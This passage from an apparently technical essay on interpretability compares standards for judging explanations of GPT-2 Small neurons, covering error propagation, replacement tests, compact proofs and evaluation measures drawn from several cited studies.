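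Suppose the errors in the activation are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a head averages over 50 positions equally. The error in the average is then 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. Averaging doesn't weaken the signal from a neuron that responds to a topic, since the topic usually stays the same from one position to the next. If the neuron's true activation is 3 throughout, the average is also 3, and the error falls from 17 per cent of the signal to 2 per cent. But if every prediction is also 0.2 too low, the average is 0.2 too low, however many positions the head covers.

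The account's errors are probably not independent across positions. The part that comes from the current token changes at every position, so averaging should remove much of it. A wrong softmax denominator has a similar effect at every position in a text, so averaging should remove little of that error. An error from the shared positional kernel falls between these two cases, because neighbouring positions have almost the same preceding tokens. Suppose the correlation between two errors is 0.9 for adjacent positions, 0.81 for positions two apart, and so on. Averaging over 50 positions then leaves an error of 0.28, four times what would remain if the errors were independent.

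GELU also turns noise into bias. Suppose the true pre-activation is 0 at two positions, and the account is 0.5 too high at one and 0.5 too low at the other. These errors average to zero, but the resulting activations are 0.35 and −0.15, which average 0.10, while the true activation is 0 at both positions. A head that averages the activations can't remove this bias. The effect almost disappears at a pre-activation of 3, where the curve is nearly straight, so it mainly matters for text on which the neuron responds weakly.

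However, a constant bias isn't necessarily worse than noise. Adding the same amount to a neuron's activation at every position of every text has the same effect as changing the constants that the layer adds to its output. Training has already adjusted these constants to reduce the average loss, so a small change in either direction should have little effect on that loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to a bias that appears only in certain texts, such as the underestimate for the religion neuron on the Bible.

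Gibson's two possibilities can also both be true of the same neuron. The neuron's output stays in the residual stream at its own position, where it can affect later neurons and the final prediction with the full error of 0.5. An attention head that averages this output writes a smoother copy at later positions but leaves the original unchanged. Replacing the neuron could therefore do little harm through attention but considerable harm at the neuron's own position.

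Some evidence suggests that suitable heads exist. In sample attention patterns from the second layer, Gibson found many heads that seemed to attend almost entirely by position rather than by token, and suggested that they probably clean up noise from the first layer. The patterns came from a single text, the Bible, and don't show how strongly those heads read any particular neuron.

### Two neurons that write in opposite directions

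Neurons 300 and 704 both respond to British text, but Gibson found that they write to the residual stream in opposite directions. Gibson suggested that their outputs may partly cancel to keep the total from getting too large. If so, some of the account's errors could cancel too.

Suppose the outputs of neurons 300 and 704 are equal and opposite, so that later layers receive only the difference between their activations. On a British text, the true activations are 3 for neuron 300 and 2.5 for neuron 704, a difference of 0.5. If the bag-of-words explanation predicts 2.6 and 2.1, both predictions are 0.4 too low, but the difference is still 0.5. Replacing both neurons with their predictions therefore does no harm, but replacing only neuron 300 reduces the difference to 0.1, a fifth of its true size.

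Testing the neurons one at a time could therefore make the account look much worse than testing them together. If the errors were independent, testing them together would look worse, because an error of 0.5 in each prediction gives an error of about 0.71 in the difference. But the errors for neurons 300 and 704 should be at least partly shared, because the account uses the same kernel and the same six denominators for both, and both probably respond to many of the same tokens.

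Sharing an error in the pre-activation isn't always enough, because of GELU. Suppose neuron 704's pre-activation is always 2 lower than neuron 300's, so it takes more evidence to activate. Their combined output rises with the evidence and then levels off at about 2, which would limit the total in the way Gibson suggested.

| Text | True pre-activations | True combined output | Combined output if both pre-activations are 0.4 too low |
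|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of British English | 5 and 3 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Weak evidence | 1 and −1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With strong evidence, both neurons are on the nearly straight part of the curve, so their errors cancel. Only neuron 300 is clearly active when the evidence is weak, so its error remains.

All of these numbers are invented. Gibson didn't report how close to opposite the two outputs are or how much they cancel in practice. Replacing each neuron separately and then both together could settle the matter.

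### Replacing attention with averages over a corpus

Researchers have come closest to testing a bag-of-words account by replacement on attention heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced the output of every head in a model with an average that ignores word order. They first ran the model on about 2 million tokens of web text. For each head, they recorded the average attention one token gives another when both are present. They also recorded each token's average value vector.

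To replace the head on a new text, they looked up the average attention for each token present, rescaled these values to add up to one, and used the resulting shares to weight an average of the value vectors. For example, if the current token "the" typically gives 0.2 of its attention to "colour" and 0.1 each to "of" and "in", a text with just those three earlier tokens gives them shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Like Gibson's account, this replacement depends on which tokens occur, but it takes into account the current token rather than the distance to the earlier ones.

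Adler and colleagues tested the replacement on Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in each model's training. They used 100,000 tokens of new text and replaced attention wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65 per cent of positions.

Up to about training step 100, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although the models had already learnt enough to reduce their losses by more than three nats. The difference began to grow at around step 128 and rose sharply from step 1,000 to step 2,000, when Pythia's induction heads form. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next, so it depends on token order.

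Adler and colleagues also compared the two larger Pythia models with OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different architecture and training data. By the latest point they compared, the replacement greatly impaired all three models.

| Model | Normal loss | Loss with averaged attention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.85 | about 5.3 | 2.49 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.65 | about 5.5 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.41 | about 5.1 | 2.66 |

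With a gap of 2.5 nats, the model gives the correct next token about a twelfth of the probability it otherwise would. The full effect of ignoring order is probably larger, because about a third of the positions kept their own attention. When Adler and colleagues extended the replacement to 80 per cent of positions in the smallest model, the gap appeared at the same point in training but ended up larger.

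The early success is less impressive than it sounds, because an order-free account is almost exact for a model that does not yet use token order. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, compared with more than 20 at the end. The early heads did little more than average over the tokens in context, and what the models had learnt was in their embeddings, value vectors and neurons.

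For two finished models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B (a small Google model from 2024), Adler and colleagues compared the replacement with shuffling the earlier tokens. The table shows the average increase in loss, in nats, over 48 prompts for the worked examples and 60 for each of the other types.

| Prompt | GPT-2, averaged attention | GPT-2, shuffled text | Gemma, averaged attention | Gemma, shuffled text |
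|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Five worked examples of a task | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens, not repeated | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

On ordinary text, the replacement raises the loss about as much as shuffling does, which fits the idea that it mainly loses order. The last row fits this idea less well. Adler and colleagues call the replacement harmless on random tokens, but in Gemma it adds 2 nats even though there is no meaningful order to lose. The averaged outputs probably push later layers into an unusual state, which is a risk in any replacement test. In GPT-2, the replacement lowers the loss by 0.82, which is also a change in the model's behaviour, even though the predictions improve.

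These results are only weak evidence against Gibson's account, because Adler and colleagues replaced heads in all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, but the account covers only the six contextual heads. Replacing just those six would probably do much less damage, and the same method could test this.

The work also shows that a simplified part can predict well and still be a poor replacement for the real one. Adler and colleagues used attention averaged over the whole corpus to predict the average vector of each common token in GPT-2 Small, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 averaged over the layers. This calculation leaves out any tendency of a head to attend more to a token when that token's vector is unusual. The omission lowered the similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer, but Adler and colleagues argue that the missing term accounts for much of what the model does with a particular context.

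### Replacing activations with guesses from verbal explanations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested verbal explanations by using them inside a model. They first replaced the neurons in the sixth layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the neurons' combined output. The transcoder has 32,768 units, called latents, but only 32 are active on any token, in the hope that each latent has a simpler meaning than a neuron.

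A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation for each latent. A second model, Llama 3 8B, then read the explanation and some text, and rated from zero to ten how active the latent should be on the last token. Its ratings were often far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled each latent's ratings to make their distribution resemble that of its real activations. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, for example, only about the top thousandth of its ratings stay above zero. Paulo and Belrose then kept the 32 largest rescaled ratings for each token and ran the rest of the model with them.

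Paulo and Belrose express the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia:

| What replaces the layer's neurons | Pythia version with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | One trained on 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from explanations | One trained on 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros | About the same as with predicted activations |
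| Predicted activations without rescaling | One with hardly any training |

Using the explanations therefore worked about as well as switching the whole layer off. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the latents with predictions, the predictions did more damage than zeros if the latents were chosen at random, and about as much as zeros if the latents were those with the best-scoring explanations. The predictions did better than zeros when they exactly matched the distribution of real activations. They expected that rating 100,000 texts instead of 10,000 would get close to this, but couldn't afford to check.

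The main problem was false positives. Specificity is the share of inactive cases that an explanation predicts correctly. With a specificity of 99 per cent, the simulator would wrongly activate about 330 latents on every token, ten times the number that should be active. The measured specificity was about 80 per cent, which gives over 6,500 false positives per token. Rescaling removed many of them, but it also set many correct predictions to zero.

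Ordinary scoring can easily understate how often a predicted activation is wrong. Paulo and Belrose chose their best explanations with a test that used 100 texts on which the latent was active and 100 on which it wasn't. An explanation that identified every active text and had a specificity of 99 per cent would make one mistake on that test, giving it a precision of 99 per cent. If every explanation in the layer were that accurate, only about 9 per cent of the latents predicted to be active on a given token would really be active.

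Gibson's account is less prone to this problem because it predicts a graded value instead of picking 32 units out of thousands. But its errors can still add up when it replaces many neurons at once. If 100 neurons each have an error of 0.1 and write equally strongly in unrelated directions, the combined error is about as large as an error of 1 in a single neuron. If they all write in the same direction and their errors have the same sign, it is as large as an error of 10. So even if replacing each neuron on its own causes only a small loss, replacing them all may cause a large one.

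### Whether knowing that a neuron fires is enough

If later layers mainly depended on whether a neuron fires, errors in its exact activation would matter much less. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) argues for something like this in GPT-2 Small, claiming that a layer's neurons make binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, while their exact activations determine how much those tokens receive.

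Balogh measured how much each token needed nonlinear processing by fitting the best linear approximation to the last layer's feed-forward output and taking the size of the error. Balogh classed the quarter of tokens with the largest errors as needing nonlinear processing, then tried to predict which tokens these were from eight neurons, using either their exact activations or only whether each activation exceeded 0.1.

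| Information from the eight neurons | Accuracy on the yes-or-no decision | Share of variance explained in output size |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each neuron fires | 79.2% | 22% |
| Exact activations | 78.8% | 36% |

Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to firing loses essentially no information about the decision. But always answering "no" would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and both versions improve on this by only about 4 percentage points. Their scores may be similar mainly because the prediction method could extract little from these eight neurons in either form. The slightly higher score for firing can't mean that it contains more information, because the exact activations determine which neurons fire. Balogh also defined the decision by setting a threshold on a continuous quantity, and GPT-2 need not use any such threshold.

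Balogh has stronger evidence that firing patterns are related to how much the layer matters. Seven neurons in the last layer fire on most tokens. Removing the layer's entire feed-forward output raised the loss by about 0.10 nats when all seven fired and by 0.36 when none did. An eighth neuron, number 2123, fired on 94.7 per cent of tokens where none of the seven fired, but on only 0.5 per cent of tokens where all seven did. Balogh compared this pattern with 1,000 random choices of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, and none showed as large a difference.

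Balogh reports that neuron 2123 and one of the seven, neuron 2, are 95.7 per cent "mutually exclusive", which means that both fire on only 4.3 per cent of the tokens on which at least one fires. Two unrelated neurons with the same firing rates would score about 89 per cent. Neurons 2123 and 2 do fire together less often than chance would predict, but much of the high percentage comes from how rarely neuron 2123 fires.

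None of these experiments ran the model with binary activations. Removing a whole layer shows where its output matters, but not how much of the detail in that output the model needs. Switching off neuron 2123 changed perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by less than 0.1 per cent, so the neuron indicates what the layer is doing but has almost no effect of its own. A direct test would give each neuron only two possible outputs, such as its average activation when it fires and its average when it doesn't. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on half of its firings and 3.5 on the other half, the simplified neuron would fire whenever the real one does, but it would output 2 every time, which is off by 1.5.

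Balogh's figures suggest that such errors would matter, since exact activations explained considerably more of the variation in output size. The errors would also be hardest to repair in the last layer, because no attention head follows it to average them. There is little evidence about larger models. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large at the same neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small, but neuron 2123 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 2123 in another. The failure to find the pattern there is therefore not evidence for or against binary routing in those models.

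### Simplified parts on unfamiliar text

A replacement that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on tasks that included completing computer code and modeling Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets such as "([])". They then simplified the models' internal vectors, either by keeping only a few dimensions or by grouping similar vectors into clusters, and compared the simplified models with the originals.

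The simplified versions matched the originals better on data like the training set than on data that differed from it systematically. For example, suppose a model learns from brackets nested up to four deep, and a researcher sorts its internal vectors into four clusters, one for each depth. The clusters lose almost nothing on the training data. The original model may also handle a depth of five, but the simplified one has no cluster for that depth and has to treat it as one of the other four.

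Friedman and colleagues also found cases in which the simplified model generalised better than the original. A faithful replacement has to reproduce any mistakes the original makes on unfamiliar input, or it will make the original seem more reliable there than it is. Someone who looked only at the loss would miss this problem and count these cases as successes.

An average loss could also hide how poorly Gibson's account works on unusual texts. If one page in fifty is scripture or program code, and the account raises the loss by 0.5 nats on those pages and not at all on the rest, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would show this.

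## Which error standard suits which use

After the first check, Gibson contrasted two standards for judging an account, the decision boundary and the L2 distance, but there are others. Different standards can rank the same two accounts differently, even on a handful of positions.

### Two accounts at ten positions

This invented example lists a neuron's activation at ten positions, sorted by size, with the predictions of two explanations. The last row shows how steeply the model's loss rises with the activation. It is negative where a higher activation would help the model predict the next token.

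| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Account A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Account B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.4 |

Account A is always 0.5 too high. Account B is exactly right at nine positions and 1.5 too low at position 10. With a firing threshold of 1.25, the neuron fires at the last three positions.

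| Standard | Account A | Account B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| L2 distance | 1.58 | 1.50 | B |
| FVU | 0.156 | 0.141 | B |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.96 | A |
| Precision and recall | 0.60 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | B |
| Average change in loss | 0 | +0.06 | A |

Account A loses precision because its offset lifts positions 6 and 7 over the threshold. The same offset leaves the average loss unchanged because the slopes add up to zero, as they roughly should over a long text in a trained model. Account B's only error falls where the loss is most sensitive to the neuron, and raises the loss there by 0.6 nats. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation, which is crude for an error of 1.5. Much of A's advantage on the loss comes from increases and decreases cancelling out. The average absolute change is 0.05 nats for A and 0.06 for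 B.

Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction would make A perfect by every standard, so A better describes what drives the neuron. But B is the better choice for sorting texts without that correction.

### What a good score guarantees

| Standard | What a good score guarantees | What it can hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on the error | No input in a stated set has a larger error | Whether errors near the limit ever occur | Often prohibitive |
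| L2 distance or FVU | Large errors are rare in the tested text | Where the errors fall, and whether they share a cause | One run of the model over the text |
| Correlation | A straight-line correction would make the predictions accurate | A constant offset or a wrong scale | The same run |
| Precision and recall | The account finds most firings and raises few false alarms | How strongly the neuron responds, and errors at other thresholds | The same run, on enough text to contain many firings |
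| Change in loss | The model predicts that text about as well with the account in place | Changes that cancel, and errors in neurons with little effect | At least one more run for each neuron or group |

A proved limit on the error is the strongest of these standards because several others follow from it. If no error exceeds 0.2, the explanation correctly predicts whether the neuron fires wherever the true value is more than 0.2 from the threshold. Replacing the neuron's value with the predicted one can then change the loss by at most 0.2 times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to that value. But the limit doesn't guarantee a good correlation. If a neuron's value only varies between 0 and 0.1, an explanation that always predicts 0.05 meets the limit but captures none of the variation.

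The FVU limits how often large errors occur. The square of a two-standard-deviation error is four times the variance, so at the median FVU that Gibson reports, 0.1426, at most 3.6 per cent of the tested positions can have an error that large. This limit holds for any distribution of errors, but only for the tested text.

The largest error in a sample doesn't prove that no other input has a larger one. GPT-2 Small has about 10^4,814 possible inputs of full length, so nobody can run them all, and a proof has to be based on the weights. A proof can also limit an average over all inputs instead of the largest error, and researchers have proved limits of this kind for some very small models.

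### Proofs about small models

People who want strict bounds worry that small errors will grow as they pass through a network. Suppose each of twelve layers adds an error of up to 0.1 and can increase the error it receives by half. The total error could then reach 25.7, so a small error in every layer doesn't guarantee a small error in the output.

They also distrust tests on text because these cover only the texts someone chose. If 1,000 independent samples contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The test also doesn't cover text that someone writes deliberately to cause the error.

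In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs. They trained 151 transformers to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models had one attention head each and no neurons or LayerNorm, and averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, then copies what it attends to. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, so order matters very little and these models come close to the bag-of-words ideal.

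Only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs are possible, so the researchers could prove a model's exact accuracy by running all of them. They then used their explanation to write shorter proofs, in which a program computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Accuracy is at least | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
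| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the fact that larger integers get more attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also limit the noise in attention without multiplying out its matrices | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

Separating attention from copying reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about 4 million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It works because the head's output is an average, so if the model is right on every sequence with at most three different integers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them.

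The weaker results are largely due to noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and nearly all of the product is a single pattern in which larger integers score higher. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, what remained after removing the main patterns could change the difference between two integers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring integers differ by about 7, so the remainder is nearly harmless.

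Calculating the 1.85 figure requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof has to avoid. Setting an upper limit on the size of each remainder separately and multiplying the limits gives 43, which is too large an error to rule out that the head ranks 57 above 63. A way of measuring the matrices that takes less computation gives 2,732, which is useless because the whole range from 0 to 63 spans only about 440. A more careful calculation lowered the limit to 5.67, less than one step between integers.

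The four remainders don't combine in the worst possible way, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, the difficulty would probably be worse in GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, LayerNorm and GELU. Gross and colleagues leave models with neurons and LayerNorm to future work.

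### The case for accepting some error

The same results can support looser standards. The researchers explained what the head does in the same way in every proof, but the accuracy they could prove ranged from 95 per cent to almost zero, depending on how each proof handled the parts it simplified. A poor bound on accuracy is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. An explanation may correctly identify the words that drive a neuron and still leave an error that nobody can describe briefly.

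The worst case may also never occur in text. For example, the bound on the error from splitting the keys allows for a transfer of attention that ordinary prose is unlikely to produce. It seems unreasonable to reject an account because of a text nobody would write if the aim is to understand what the neuron usually does.

Someone who prefers strict bounds could reply that calling the error noise makes a claim about the network. Gross and colleagues compared models on proofs of the same type and found tighter bounds where the main pattern made up more of the attention, so a loose bound partly reflects what the explanation misses. Strange text also isn't that rare, since web pages contain logs, tables and lists of product codes, and people who attack a model search for inputs that make it behave unusually.

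The evidence should be in proportion to the claim. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity, but Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. For claims about ordinary text, a large sample with separate results for each kind of text seems good enough. Claims about every possible input need a proof, however large the sample.

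### Testing the measures themselves

Some measures are poor guides even for modest claims. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by damaging labels that were correct or nearly so. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed about half of the inputs that a label covers, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they roughly doubled the number of inputs by adding random ones, which makes the label too broad. A measure passed if the damage lowered its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of the units.

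Six of the eight settings used image models. The other two used GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, where the units were the outputs for 500 common next tokens. Unlike neurons inside the network, each of these outputs has an obvious correct label: the token it predicts. The table shows how often the score fell in GPT-2 Small.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation | 97% | 100% |
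| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest responses | 69% | 48% |
| Recall | 98% | 0% |
| Precision | 47% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 1% | 17% |

Across all settings, five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do either). Precision and recall each failed when used alone, because precision favours labels that are too narrow and recall can't detect labels that are too broad.

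Most failures came from neurons firing rarely. Suppose a label perfectly matches a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand. Adding an equal number of false positives to the label lowers accuracy by only 0.001, but it lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. F1 and correlation would fall by about as much if the neuron fired on one input in a million.

Correlation fails when half the sample comes from the strongest responses, which supports Huang and colleagues' objection to the scores of GPT-4's labels.

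Researchers oversample strong responses because a person or a large model has to judge every input, which is expensive. A bag-of-words explanation needs no judge, and once its table exists, predicting the response at another position takes almost no computation. There is therefore little reason not to score it on a large random sample and report results on any extra passages separately.

The 18 measures didn't include the FVU, the largest error or the change in loss. For a perfectly labelled neuron that rarely fires, removing half of the label's cases would raise the FVU from 0 to 0.5, and doubling them with false ones would raise it to about 1, so the FVU would pass both tests. But it would give the label with false cases the same score as never predicting firing, even though that label covers every firing and half of its predictions of firing are correct. The correlation of 0.71 better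 reflects what the label captures.

The largest error would be a poor measure of a label. A single wrong case already produces an error of 1, the maximum for yes-or-no values, so further wrong cases can't raise it.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure could pick the correct label over wrong ones for units with known functions. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity (0.87) and F1 (0.81). The version of correlation that oversamples strong responses scored 0.66. They suggest that F1 does worse because reducing activations to yes or no loses information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

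Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant offsets, unlike correlation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one image model, the cosine similarity score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures didn't change. They consider this a defect because the next layer can absorb a constant into its biases. That is a good reason to ignore an offset in the neuron's activations, but not one in an explanation's predictions, because nothing absorbs that offset when someone uses the explanation to predict whether the neuron fires or to replace the neuron.

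Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests is a minimum requirement. The tests also check only which inputs activate a unit, not how the unit affects the output.

### How much the strongest responses matter

The inputs that activate a neuron most may account for little of what it does, although researchers usually look at those inputs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting each unit to zero in turn and recording how much the accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set.

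| Images with the strongest activation | Average share of a unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent has nearly eight times the effect of an average one, but these images are too few to account for much of the total. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top 10 per cent of images accounting for 12 per cent of it in the first layer and 39 per cent in the last group of layers.

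These shares may not carry over to GPT-2. Setting a unit to zero also changes the output on images where its activation is ordinary, which spreads the effect across more images. Setting it to its average activation instead might concentrate the effect more in its strongest responses. A language neuron that is near zero on most tokens could also have a much larger share of its effect in its strongest responses, but checking this would require repeating the measurement on such neurons.

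Still, the result shows how an explanation can miss part of what a unit responds to. One late unit in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An explanation based on its top images would mention only snow, and its errors on dogs would look like noise. A simple precaution, for bag-of-words explanations too, is to test whether anything predicts the errors, such as the subject, the kind of text or the current token. If something does, the errors aren't just noise. By this test, the underestimate for the religion neuron on the Bible is a specific fault with a probable cause.

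Oikarinen and Weng describe units with weighted sums of concepts, the nearest equivalent in vision to a bag of words. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the better of their two versions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice that of the best earlier method. That version got only 0.07 on a replacement score like that of Bills and colleagues, but based on the loss. A score of 0 on this measure is no better than fixing the unit at its average.

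The researchers found that the replacement score rises with the square of the correlation. Their averages also fit a more specific rule, which is an inference from their figures:

replacement score ≈ 1 − √(1 − r²).

The two versions of their method had correlations of 0.38 and 0.29, for which the rule gives scores of 0.074 and 0.044. The measured scores were 0.073 and 0.043. The rule makes sense if the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error, because √(1 − r²) is the share of the typical error that remains after the best straight-line correction. At a correlation of 0.95, the rule would give a score of about 0.69. If it held for a neuron in GPT-2 Small, replacing the neuron's output with predictions that had that correlation with the whole activation would still increase the loss by nearly a third as much as fixing the neuron at its average.

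### Matching standards to uses

The pairings in this table are inferences from the studies above. None of the papers recommends them as a set.

| Use | Standard | Baseline to beat | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding neurons worth study | Correlation | A token look-up table | Random, unaltered text |
| Labelling them | Precision and recall | A broader label and a narrower one | Random text and near misses |
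| Predicting behaviour on new text | FVU for values, precision and recall for firing | The neuron's average for that kind of text | Unaltered text from new sources, scored by kind |
| Replacing a component | Change in the output at each position, and in the loss | The neuron fixed at its average activation | Text that the altered model will have to handle |
| Proving a guarantee | Proved limit | The limit that holds without the account | No sample is enough; the proof must define the allowed inputs |

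When the aim is to find neurons worth studying, an offset or a wrong scale matters little, because someone will examine the neuron anyway. The median correlation of 0.9485 that Gibson reports is more than good enough for this purpose. But Gibson's test can't show that the bag-of-words explanation beats a token look-up table. The current token is " the" at every position measured, so a table based on the current token would predict the same value everywhere and have no correlation. A fair comparison needs ordinary text, where the current token varies.

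A label needs a test that can show whether it is too broad or too narrow. For neuron 704, one could compare "Commonwealth versus American English" with the narrower "British spelling" and the broader "text about Britain". An Australian report on baseball or an American essay on the House of Commons would help distinguish these labels, but random pages rarely would. The researcher should report precision and recall at several thresholds, since a label may fit only the strong responses.

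For predictions on new text, a low overall FVU can be too easy to achieve. If an astronomy neuron is high on astronomy pages and low elsewhere, anyone who knows a page's subject can predict most of the variation without a table of 50,257 weights. A better test is whether the explanation predicts differences between pages on the same subject. The acceptable error depends on the size of the differences one wants to predict. An error of 0.5 is small enough to distinguish activations of 0 and 3 but too large to distinguish 2.8 and 3.

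A bag-of-words explanation that replaces a neuron must match its offset and scale, which correlation ignores. Correlation takes little compute, but here it is useful only for choosing which explanations to test in full. If several neurons will be replaced, they must be replaced together in the test, because the replacements' errors may cancel or add up.

An error guarantee is useful only if it is tighter than what we would know without the explanation. For each head, the contextual contribution is essentially an average of readings, so it always lies between the lowest and highest reading. An error bound as wide as that range is worthless. The total variation bound is much tighter for the step it covers, but until someone proves a limit on the misplaced attention, it holds only for texts on which someone has measured that attention.
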